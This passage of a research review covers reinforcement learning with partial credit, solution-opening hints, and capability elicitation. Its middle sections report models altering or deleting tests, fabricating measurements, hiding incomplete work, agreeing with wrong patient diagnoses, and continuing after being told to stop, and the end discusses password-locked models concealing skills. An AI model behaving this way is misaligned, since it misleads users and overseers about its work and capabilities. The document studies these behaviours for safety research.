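Trainers can also use a reference solution to start the model closer to the answer, by putting the first part of it in the prompt instead of scoring attempts against it. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did this in *POPE* with problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, each of up to 32,000 tokens.

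For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of the solution from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of it. Half of the training prompts for these problems included the opening. Only a correct final answer earned reward, and the model never trained on the text of the opening. The table shows how the models did after training on the same hard problems, without openings.

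| Training problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard, half with openings | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard, plus 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard, half with openings, plus 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came from ordinary all-or-nothing training, which raised it from 0.6% to 13.6%. Supplying the first steps added about two more points to pass@1 and nearly ten points to pass@16.

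A model with a small chance of solving a problem can easily fail it 128 times in a row. When Qu and colleagues retested the untrained model, it succeeded 0.57% of the time, and at that rate 128 straight failures happen about 48% of the time. The model therefore probably had a small chance of solving many of the problems it had failed 128 times.

Openings helped far more when the training set also contained easy problems. On this mixed set without openings, success on the hard problems levelled off early, at a lower level than when the model trained on the hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the tasks that already earn reward at the expense of those that don't. In a small demonstration with one hard problem, adding an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while adding a closely related easy problem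 sped it up slightly. As in Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiment, the plateau came from the mix of tasks.

The scores in the table are for problems the models trained on, so they could partly reflect memorized answers. Adding openings also helped on other problems, raising pass@1 on HMMT 2025 from 31.0% (training on hard problems alone) to 37.8%.

In one variation, Qu and colleagues told the model to continue from the opening without repeating or paraphrasing any of it. This raised success on problems that came with an opening but lowered it on problems that did not. Their explanation is that restating and reconsidering the early steps lets the model practise from positions it could reach by itself, and that without this it gets better at finishing solutions but not much better at starting them.

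Fu and colleagues used 382 problems from the same collection to compare their method, point matching, directly with POPE. Point matching succeeded on 3.5% of attempts and POPE on 1.2%. But their version of POPE supplied only one paragraph of the solution and told the model to re-derive each step without copying or rephrasing the paragraph. A similar instruction, without the demand to re-derive each step, had reduced the benefit for Qu and colleagues. The comparison may therefore underrate POPE.

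### Openings that a trained model stops using

POPE's training changes both how well a model starts a solution and how well it finishes, so it doesn't separate the two. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated them using Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines three or four numbers to make a target. A computer can list every solution, so they knew which openings (the first number and operation) could work. For example, to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, a solver can start with "4 ×" and complete it as either 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7.

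The chance of solving a puzzle $x$ through a particular opening $b$ is a product:

$$P(\text{solve through } b \mid x) = P(\text{choose } b \mid x)\times P(\text{finish} \mid x, b).$$

Ordinary sampling can show that the product is small, but not which factor makes it small. Zhou and Li wrote the opening for the model, so they could estimate the second factor separately.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also examined a public model trained with GRPO. Neither run used partial credit, so the results bear on plateaus only indirectly. Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

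Zhou and Li measured how likely the same valid solutions were under an early and a late version of the model. Most of the change was at the start of the solutions. On average, each token up to the first operation had become about 90 times less likely, compared with 1.3 times for each later token.

Zhou and Li next supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and counted how often the model found a valid solution that began that way. In the PPO run, this happened in 1.8% of attempts without the opening and 21.2% with it. In the GRPO run, it rose from 10.4% to 18.8%. The PPO model had used 28 of the openings at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given these openings, the step-275 model finished 52.9% of attempts, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model, so it had at least roughly kept the ability to complete solutions from them.

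Some of this success needs no skill, because an opening leaves fewer ways to go wrong. Zhou and Li calculated that, on average, 7.0% of the remaining arithmetic paths reach the target in the main PPO test and 11.5% do for the 28 abandoned openings. The model did much better than random arithmetic in both cases. On puzzles with four numbers, where more work remains, it finished only 4.9% of attempts, though only 1.3% of paths reach the target.

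The 28 openings were also a favourable sample because the model had once used them fairly often. In a wider set of 276 openings that the model no longer used, it finished 8.7% of attempts. Zhou and Li conclude that recovery is a matter of degree.

### Problems that the model had stopped solving

This study's strongest evidence for hidden ability comes from 33 puzzles that the model solved at step 50 but not at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each. Zhou and Li took the later model's failed attempts and inserted a workable opening where it would try again. The model then completed 17.6% of these attempts with the intended opening, compared with a path-counting estimate of 4.4%.

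In a control condition, Zhou and Li let the model try again from the same point without supplying an opening. It still found some valid solution in 11.7% of attempts, compared with 22.7% when given an opening, so about half of the recovered success did not depend on the opening. The later model had also produced no readable answers to these 33 puzzles in ordinary sampling, and Zhou and Li note that this may mix formatting problems with problems choosing an opening. At least some of what looked like lost arithmetic may have been a failure to submit an answer.

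Supplying an opening also does not always make a model better overall. The late GRPO model solved 43.4% of puzzles by any route without a supplied opening and 35.4% when it had to follow one. The opening gave the model access to a neglected route but also steered it away from the routes it usually took.

Asking the model for a different method hardly increased the variety of its solutions. But averaging some of its later layers with those from step 50 raised the share of valid solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy. This is evidence that the neglected routes were still available, because the averaging gave the model no information about any particular puzzle.

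On longer tasks, Zhou and Li gave a trained 7-billion-parameter model a first calculation that the base model had used but the trained model had not used in 64 attempts. The trained model then solved 85.0% of such cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 71.3% on the harder MATH500. It could already solve most problems in both sets by other routes, so these results show unused methods more than unsolved problems. In a separate test on Countdown, the later model's advantage in finishing a solution shrank as more of it remained.

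### How much does an opening give away?

If a model can finish a solution when given the start, it has an ability that its ordinary output didn't reveal. Whether it could have solved the whole problem depends on what the start contained. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers has at most 16 openings (four numbers times four operations), so someone who didn't know the solution could try them all. The supplied opening replaces only a small search, so it seems fair to call the rest of the ability "hidden".

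The opening of a mathematical proof can contain the one idea that makes the problem solvable. Fu and colleagues began with 601 problems that the base model had failed to solve in 16 attempts. When they supplied ten paragraphs of a solution, the model solved 382 of the problems at least once. Ten paragraphs may include most of the argument, and an evaluator could not find them by trying every possibility. Success from that point shows that the model can follow and complete an argument, but not that it could have produced the whole argument itself.

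This problem grew quickly when Zhou and Li took openings from the model's own successful attempts. If they cut an attempt just after the first operation of its final answer, the model finished correctly 99.9% of the time. The written reasoning in the opening had already worked out the rest of the solution, so they excluded these openings from their main analysis.

Failure is hard to interpret as well. The remaining 219 of the 601 problems stayed unsolved even with ten paragraphs, and Qu and colleagues suggest that some problems require knowledge a model lacks. But 16 failures are weak evidence of that, and a model may also fail because it is poor at continuing text in a style unlike its own.

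None of these studies supplied an opening to a policy stuck on a partial-credit plateau. For the policy that always submits a program passing six tests out of ten, an experimenter could write the first function of the more ambitious program and let the model continue. If the model often finished the program, a total lack of ability would be an unlikely explanation for the plateau, and stalled learning would become more plausible. This would not show whether the model could learn to write the first function itself. POPE suggests a way to find out, which is to train with the opening in half of the prompts and then test without it.

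## Observed behaviour: do models settle for less or exploit the test?

The restraint reading predicts that a model will cheat less if it can get an acceptable result honestly. Experiments on finished models partly support this. Some models cheat far less when they have an honest way out, and one did so when it could see that partial work would count. The evidence from training is weaker, because when researchers directly compared rewards with and without partial credit, the model ended up cheating almost the same amount.

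### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily models cheat by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value, such as 5 where the function should return 4. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second test contradicts it. The prompt tells the model to prioritise the instructions over the tests. Any program that passes every test must have cheated, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

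The tasks were 103 hard competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, OpenAI's o3 49% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 about 50%, while GPT-4.1 rarely cheated. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

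Prompt wording made a large difference to cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting tasks under the loosest prompt and on 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The loosest prompt asked the model to pass all the tests, so some of that cheating may have been an attempt to follow instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 each still cheated more than 85% of the time under a prompt without that request.

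Models could submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed. On average across all models, repeated submissions raised success on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to cheat after honest attempts fail.

### What an honest exit changes

The SWE-bench prompt already told models to stop if they found a flawed test, but the experiment gave them no way to end the run. Zhong and colleagues then let a model that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

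Some of this drop may have occurred because a run that ends early leaves fewer chances to cheat. That is unlikely to be the main reason, since repeated submissions had added only about five percentage points to the average cheating rate, and GPT-5's rate fell by 45 points.

So for some models, an honest alternative greatly reduces cheating. This result applies only loosely to partial credit, because a model that stops hands the problem to a person and flags that something is wrong, while a model on a partial-credit plateau can submit an incomplete program for a score of 0.6 without disclosing that it is incomplete.

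The tasks also differ, because no model can honestly pass an impossible task, while a policy on a plateau may be missing a full solution that exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar distinction between ImpossibleBench, which tests whether a model will fabricate a pass when no honest one is possible, and its own tasks, which test whether a model takes shortcuts when honest solutions are available.

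### Telling a model that partial work counts

A 2026 experiment came closer to testing the restraint reading by varying the partial credit itself. Researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to write a function that recognizes prime numbers. One of the six tests wrongly required the function to reject 7. The model could read the scoring script, which the researchers prepared in two versions. One gave reward only for passing all six tests, so a correct program earned 0. The other gave the share of tests passed, so the same program earned 5/6.

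DeepSeek v4 Pro was more than ten times as likely to cheat under the all-or-nothing script as under the one that gave partial credit. It cheated more under the all-or-nothing script whether or not the prompt explicitly prohibited fitting the program to the tests. This is the most direct evidence for the restraint reading, because the two scripts differed only in whether incomplete work earned credit.

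However, the incentives in the ten-test example don't explain this result. In that example, partial credit deters hacking because a model whose hack fails loses the guaranteed 0.6. Here the hack was certain to satisfy the script, so a reward-maximizing model would have cheated in both versions. The model also cheated slightly less when the partial credit was smaller, which is the opposite of what those incentives would produce.

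The researchers concluded that the model's behaviour depended on whether it failed totally or only partially. They speculated that it might cheat more when the scoring seems unfair. Their guess about the lower rate of cheating at small amounts of credit, in which they had little confidence, was that having fewer tests may have led the model to treat the faulty one as a trap.

Giving the model an honest alternative also reduced cheating in this puzzle. The rate fell from 12.2% to 0.4% when the model had a tool for asking the user a question, and to 0.04% when it could correct the faulty test. The researchers call the puzzle highly contrived because it left no legitimate way to earn full reward.

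Both this experiment and ImpossibleBench used models with fixed weights. They show how a finished model behaves when it has been given the terms, which is where restraint was already the strongest explanation. Neither can show what happens in training where each successful hack makes the next one more likely.

### Partial credit while the model is still learning

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) varied partial credit during training and measured reward hacking. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode, in an environment where a loophole let a program replace its own tests.

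In an earlier version of this environment, the untrained model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of its attempts. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it hacked on about 79% of the evaluation problems. A model trained without the loophole hacked on almost none. Training also turned very rare hacks into usual behaviour with Prime Intellect's planted loopholes.

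Wong and colleagues compared an all-or-nothing reward with one proportional to the number of tests passed. With partial credit, hacking took over slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant, and the final amount of hacking was about the same. They say the experiment produced no clear results. It gives little support to the restraint interpretation, because any delay was short.

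Under partial credit, hacking took longer to take over after the model's first hack, but the first hack itself came no later. The first 50 hacks received smaller advantages on average, which Wong and colleagues attribute to the higher average reward of the other attempts.

A short calculation suggests that this protection would be weakest on a settled plateau. Take a group of 16 attempts in which one hack scores 1:

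| Scores of the other 15 attempts | Hack's advantage before dividing by the standard deviation | Hack's advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.94 | 3.9 |
| Eight at 0.8 and seven at 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| All 0.6 | 0.38 | 3.9 |

While partial scores still vary, the hack gets about half the advantage it would get among total failures. Once every other attempt scores 0.6, GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the hack's full advantage. An algorithm without that step would keep most of the protection from partial credit. Wong and colleagues did not test this, and their runs did not start from a plateau.

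In rare cases (two runs, one of them without the loophole), partial credit also led the model to write longer and longer answers, until nearly all of them hit the length limit and it stopped solving problems. Wong and colleagues think partial credit sometimes gave a partly correct answer a more negative advantage than a long, useless one, so training favoured the useless one.

### Why easier problems reduced hacking in training

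Problem difficulty mattered more than partial credit. Wong and colleagues built three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems. Without monitoring, all runs on the hardest set ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Extending those runs to 800 steps, double their original length, barely changed the result, so easier problems did not only delay hacking.

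The definition of hacking may explain part of the gap. A run counts as hacking once its hacks outnumber its correct answers, and correct answers are more common on easy problems. But models trained on easier problems also performed better on a shared test set, even among runs that hacked.

The likely explanation is that honest full solutions compete with hacks. When half of a group already earns full reward honestly, a hack earns no more than those attempts do. On a partial-credit plateau, full solutions are rare or absent, so a hack can outscore everything else in its group. The experiment therefore suggests that reinforcing honest full solutions protects a model from learning to hack better than reinforcing honest partial results does.

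ImpossibleBench found the reverse relationship with difficulty, with models cheating more on the impossible versions of tasks whose originals were easier. Models could not pass these versions honestly, however easy the original was. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating may take longer on a hard task, because the model still has to understand the software.

A model's earlier training also affects whether it exploits the test. In another set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned large models on data in which only about 1% of examples involved cheating. Reinforcement learning then brought these models to nearly 100% reward hacking within a few hundred steps, but it did not do so with base models that had not been trained on the cheating examples. The two kinds of model would therefore start partial-credit training with very different chances of hacking.

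### When the partial credit pays for the exploit

In the examples so far, models earned partial credit for honest work and could get full reward by hacking. Models can also hack their way to partial credit, as the Lua-writing models did when they printed a fixed string to earn a reward of 0.2.

Luo, Tan and colleagues gave no partial credit when training DeepCoder-14B, an open coding model they released in 2025. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that they avoided it because it can lead a model to print memorized answers to public tests or to settle for passing simple edge cases. A program had to pass every test or, if a problem had many tests, the 15 hardest, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. Using the hardest tests reduces the bias towards easy ones.

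The team's reason for this design decision is plausible, but it is not an experimental finding. The model card from Agentica, one of the two organizations behind DeepCoder, gives the training recipe and benchmark scores but doesn't compare the two kinds of reward. DeepCoder's good results show that a model can learn well without partial credit, but not that partial credit would have made it cheat.

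All-or-nothing reward also makes faulty tests more dangerous. If one of six tests is wrong, only a program that games the faulty test earns reward, whereas partial credit would give an honest program 5/6. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only problems whose official solutions passed all the tests. Without such a filter, a training set could accidentally include tasks like those in ImpossibleBench.

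Li and colleagues provide some evidence for DeepCoder's concern. Among 318 problems where a group contained both nearly correct programs and programs with an unhelpful approach, partial credit gave the highest score to an unhelpful program in 36.5% of cases. Some of the unhelpful programs were fitted to the tests, but others were genuine attempts that were too slow or used the wrong algorithm, so the figure does not measure how often a model cheats.

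In a second environment from Wong and colleagues, the model exploited the reward by settling for partial credit. Qwen3-4B answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient was wrong. Training on this reward made the model go along with wrong suggestions. Effective monitors lowered the rate at which it did so by about 23 percentage points, to that of a model trained without the loophole.

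This has the same structure as the ten-test example. A policy that always agrees with the patient scores 1 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, or 0.75 on average. If a policy that ignores the patient scores 0 for wrong answers, it has to be right more than 75% of the time to do better. Agreement is the cautious choice for a model with limited medical knowledge, but it is also the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent. Someone who saw only a reward curve level off at 0.75 might mistake this policy for a restrained one.

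How much a partial reward encourages hacking depends on what it measures. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares three ways of scoring the progress of agents that carry out tasks on websites. The first rewards visible activity, such as clicks and form edits. The second uses a language model to judge progress from what the page shows, and the third checks whether the website's stored data have changed as the task requires. Agents with a progress score above 0.8 had failed the task much less often when the score relied on stored data. This result measures the accuracy of the reward, so it is only indirect evidence about hacking, but an agent has less to gain from appearing busy if only changes to the stored data are rewarded.

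### Do agents settle when they could cheat?

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents on hard LiveCodeBench problems in a workspace where they could easily read or change the tests. No reward depended on the outcome, but the agents could still choose between submitting an honest failure and cheating. The table covers the 145 problems whose tests agreed with their instructions.

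| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempt that solved the problem | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Genuine attempt that failed | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Answers fitted to specific tests, or tests altered | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Test file deleted | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Outright cheating was rare. When Codex did not legitimately solve a problem, it submitted an honest but failed attempt about 94% of the time. Gemini's deletions look like tidying up, since its programs were correct in those cases. So agents often settle for an honest failure, even without a formal reward for partial work.

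The models exploited the tests more often on nine further problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. Codex fitted its program to specific tests on four of the nine, Claude on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the increase agrees with ImpossibleBench, which found that agents cheat more when tests reject honest solutions.

The heuristic solutions are the hardest to classify. They follow a structured approach that works for many of the tests but does not solve the general problem. Gabor and colleagues count them as misaligned behaviour but not as clear reward hacking, and accept that some people might prefer them as a best effort. Of Claude's 30 heuristic programs, 24 failed some of the visible tests, so most were ordinary partial solutions.

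The rate of reward hacking did not clearly rise or fall overall with newer models. It fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but Gabor and colleagues caution that the problems stayed the same while the models improved. The newer models may hack on harder tasks instead.

### Honest and misreported partial work

Whether a partial solution is honest depends partly on what the model tells the user about it. A program that passes six of ten tests is useful if the model reports the four failures but may be dangerous if the model calls it finished. A reward that counts only tests passed gives 0.6 in both cases. EvilGenie's automatic judge also examined the program itself, so its categories do not distinguish a best effort with a clear warning from the same code presented as complete.

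Models appear to misreport results on realistic tasks often enough to matter. The researchers who ran the prime-number experiment also asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a web dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds. The instructions gave the model an honest option if it failed, which was to leave the change as a draft and undo it. In one run, an overloaded machine made the timings unreliable, and the model reported a measurement it had never obtained. It invented a measurement in 38 of 100 repeats of that run's last stage. When an automated reviewer then asked whether the model had verified the speed, 109 of 691 replies contained invented figures.

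Those percentages start from a run that had already gone wrong, so they do not estimate how often the model misreports its work in general. In a separate task, the model had to add a dark colour scheme to a website and supply a screenshot, but the screenshot software did not work. In 22 of 175 complete runs, the model supplied a substitute image without telling the user.

A model's written reasoning may also include an admission that its work is incomplete, while its answer leaves this out. After a task in which OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B often took forbidden shortcuts, the researchers asked it whether the work was fully complete and correct. In 92% of cases, its written reasoning included an admission that it was not, but its answer to the user included one in only 33%. On a second task, the figures were 62% and 15%. This matters for the restraint reading because a model whose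 answers omit its failures can appear to have reached the goal when it has only stopped working towards it.

The prospect of being caught sometimes prevented misreporting. In one dashboard run, DeepSeek v4 Pro met the speed target by making the charts wrong, noted that no automatic check would detect this, and marked the work as ready. When the researchers replayed the run with a message that the check was active again, the model no longer did this. The same message did not help in a run with unreliable timings, where the model had found excuses in its reasoning to treat the target as met. It marked that work as ready in 73 of 96 replays without the message and in 55 of 57 with it.

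Some models also had trouble stopping. When DeepSeek v4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash were each just short of the speed target, the researchers told them that the project had been cancelled and needed no further work. Both frequently kept trying to reach the target, and Gemini did so even when asked to end the session. A satisficer would have had every reason to stop, so this is evidence against treating satisficing as a general trait of trained models, although it comes from a single task.

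To encourage honest partial work, trainers would have to reward the model's report on its work as well as the program. They could give 0.6 for a program that passes six tests and comes with an accurate account of the failures, and nothing for the same program with a false claim that it is complete. A policy could still stall at 0.6, and a rare hack could still become its usual behaviour. But during the plateau, training would reward the model for telling users what it had left undone.

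## Capability evaluation: what a plateau says about the most a model could do

AI developers rely on judgments that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as help a novice build a biological weapon. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn that a developer who fails to bring out a model's abilities may underestimate the harm it could do and make a catastrophic deployment decision. A partial-credit plateau makes this mistake easier, because a score that has stopped rising looks like the best the model can do.

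Whether a model "can" do a task depends on how much help it gets, so three claims need separate evidence:

| Claim | What would test it | Who could use the ability |
|---|---|---|
| The model does the task now | A few attempts with an ordinary prompt | Any user |
| It could do the task with better prompting or more attempts | Varied prompts, many samples, longer answers | A persistent user |
| It could do the task after further training | Training runs with other rewards or data | The developer, and anyone else who can train the model |

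A plateau is good evidence about what the trained model does now. It is weaker evidence about what the model could do with better prompts or more attempts, and weaker still about what it could do after further training.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails a task in all of $n$ independent attempts. If its true success rate is $s$, the chance of this happening is $(1-s)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

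$$s_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model fails all 128 independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate per attempt is about 2.3%. After 8,192 failures, an example from *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the bound is still 0.037%.

If the true rate were 1%, a user who made 500 attempts would almost certainly get at least one success, even if an evaluator had found none in 128 attempts. How much this matters depends on how easily the user can recognize a success. Someone with a set of tests can discard 499 bad programs with little effort, but someone with 500 candidate laboratory procedures would have to try them out.

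In Wu and colleagues' results, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 32% of a set of dice puzzles within 128 attempts per puzzle, and all of them within 8,192. An evaluator who stopped at 128 attempts would have judged about two thirds of the puzzles to be beyond the model.

With so many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck or through faulty reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked a base model's reasoning by hand on school mathematics questions that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 questions it solved at least once, at least one answer had sound reasoning.

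The bound applies only under the test's conditions, and small changes to them can matter. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B-Base start every answer with the word "Alright". This raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

The limit on answer length can matter even more. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) selected problems on which trained models did better than their base models when answers were limited to about 4,000 tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the base models' score on these problems rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68% at the shorter limit.

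### Does reinforcement learning reveal skills or create them?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do occasionally, evaluators could estimate what the model might do after training by sampling the base model many times. If reinforcement learning also creates new skills, that estimate could be far too low.

Yue and colleagues argue that current methods mostly make existing skills more reliable. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Distillation, which trains a model on the solutions of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

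The main opposing claim comes from work on ProRL, a method for training much longer than usual. As Wu and colleagues summarize it, base models keep up only in areas where they were already well trained, and reinforcement learning can substantially expand what a model can do in other areas.

Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's eight authors, compared the released ProRL models with their base model, using at least 1,024 attempts per question. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed every attempt at 175 that the base model solved. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, as ProRL's researchers would expect, but there too the losses (113) outnumbered the gains (39). Some gains remained even with many attempts. On a task called BoxNet, the first ProRL model solved 49% of problems within 16,384 attempts each, compared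 with 35% for the base model.

The number of attempts also affects which skills count as new. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model solved 88% at the first attempt. The base model solved 25% within 128 attempts and 90% within 4,096. Wu and colleagues count this as an expansion, but with enough attempts the base model could solve most of the puzzles.

Later studies mostly support Yue and colleagues on ordinary training. Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from. On each of four test sets, the trained models gained at most 2.1 percentage points from problems their base models had failed in all eight attempts, after subtracting problems where the reverse happened. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

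Zhang and colleagues measured how much a trained model contributes to a solution. They let the base model write the answers but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. The base model could write most of a good solution, but it needed the trained model's choices at a few points. Using the base model's own first choice at those points recovered only about half of the improvement.

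A theorem in Liu (2026), *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, supports the same view. It treats a policy as a mixture of fixed strategies, and training as a shift of probability towards the strategies that succeed most often. Suppose strategy A solves 70 of 100 problems, strategy B solves the other 30, and the base model uses each half the time. The model solves 50% of the problems on the first attempt and nearly all of them within ten. If training raises the share of strategy A to 99%, the model solves about 70% on the first attempt but only about 73% within ten. The theorem shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems. However, it assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it doesn't show whether training could produce a new one.

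In one training run that Wu and colleagues followed, the share of olympiad problems the model solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. This kind of loss is a reason to test the base model as well as the trained one.

The best evidence that training can add new skills comes from methods that give the model outside information. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 such problems, then applied reinforcement learning. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding about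 distillation, because the outside information came from a teacher. The small number of worked solutions needed is still worrying for evaluators.

The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the starting model and the stage of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a partly pretrained model improved its results whether it had one attempt or 32. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning mainly made existing solutions more frequent. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while first-attempt accuracy kept climbing. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different phases of the same run.

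In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) suggest asking whether a model could already produce a behaviour within a realistic budget. In their view, reinforcement learning creates a capability when it is combined with something that changes what the model can reach, such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. Partial credit can do this, as the warm-up on the HAS puzzles seems to have done.

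### When the same failures lead to different results

Two models with identical records of failure can respond very differently to training. In *Primitives and Paths*, Anqi Qu (2026) taught three small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Each model failed all 9,600 attempts, which puts its average success rate below about 0.03%.

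Qu then gave all three the same reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward. Two stayed at zero, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, went on to solve 48% of the test problems at the first attempt, averaged over three runs. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, although this ability was not visible in its test results. These rare successes may have given the training something to build on.

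Separate tests of the component skills were also unreliable. Qu also trained versions of the models on data in which the second operation appeared only in 300 combined examples. These models failed nearly every separate test of that operation, yet reinforcement learning raised their first-attempt success on combined problems from below 1% to between 17% and 40%.

Agents that work in a computer's command line provide similar evidence. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on narrow skills and the other on diverse skills. Their scores were about the same after supervised fine-tuning but differed substantially after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this difference to the value of having learned diverse skills first.

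The settings of a training run can matter as much as the model. Suppose that a full solution is 10,000 times rarer in the base model than a partial answer worth 0.6, and that training fully optimizes reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the base model. The ratio of full solutions to these partial answers becomes

$$\frac{\pi(\text{full})}{\pi(\text{partial})} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\,e^{(1-0.6)/\beta}.$$

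Full solutions make up about 0.5% of the two kinds of answer at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 69% at $\beta = 0.04$. Removing the partial credit while keeping $\beta$ at 0.1 also raises the share to about 69%, because the gap in reward grows from 0.4 to 1. Li and Liu note that such a threshold can make a change in behaviour look sudden. A real policy may stall before it reaches this optimum, but even at the optimum, one run at one setting would not show the most the model could do.

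### When a skill is "hidden"

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For example, it would be reasonable to ask a model to translate like a professional, but not to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt. The capability is hidden from a developer who does not know which prompt works.

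By this definition, a skill is not hidden if the model would gain it only through further training, as probably happened on the HAS puzzles. "Hidden" better describes the Countdown solutions that models could often finish from an easily guessed first step.

Evaluators may have to plan for both hidden skills and skills that require further training, because different people can exploit them. Anyone who can send prompts might find a hidden skill, so it is a risk even if the developer offers the model only through its own website. A skill that requires training is a risk if the developer publishes the weights, offers fine-tuning to customers or loses the weights to a thief. The developer's own next training run could also produce it. Filtering prompts and answers may help against hidden skills, but it does nothing once someone else has the weights.

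### Recovering a skill that researchers have concealed

Researchers can test elicitation methods by training a model to conceal a skill and then seeing which methods recover it. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, without the password, often recovered most of the skill on tasks with long answers, such as programming. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, fine-tuning recovered less of the skill, however many there were.

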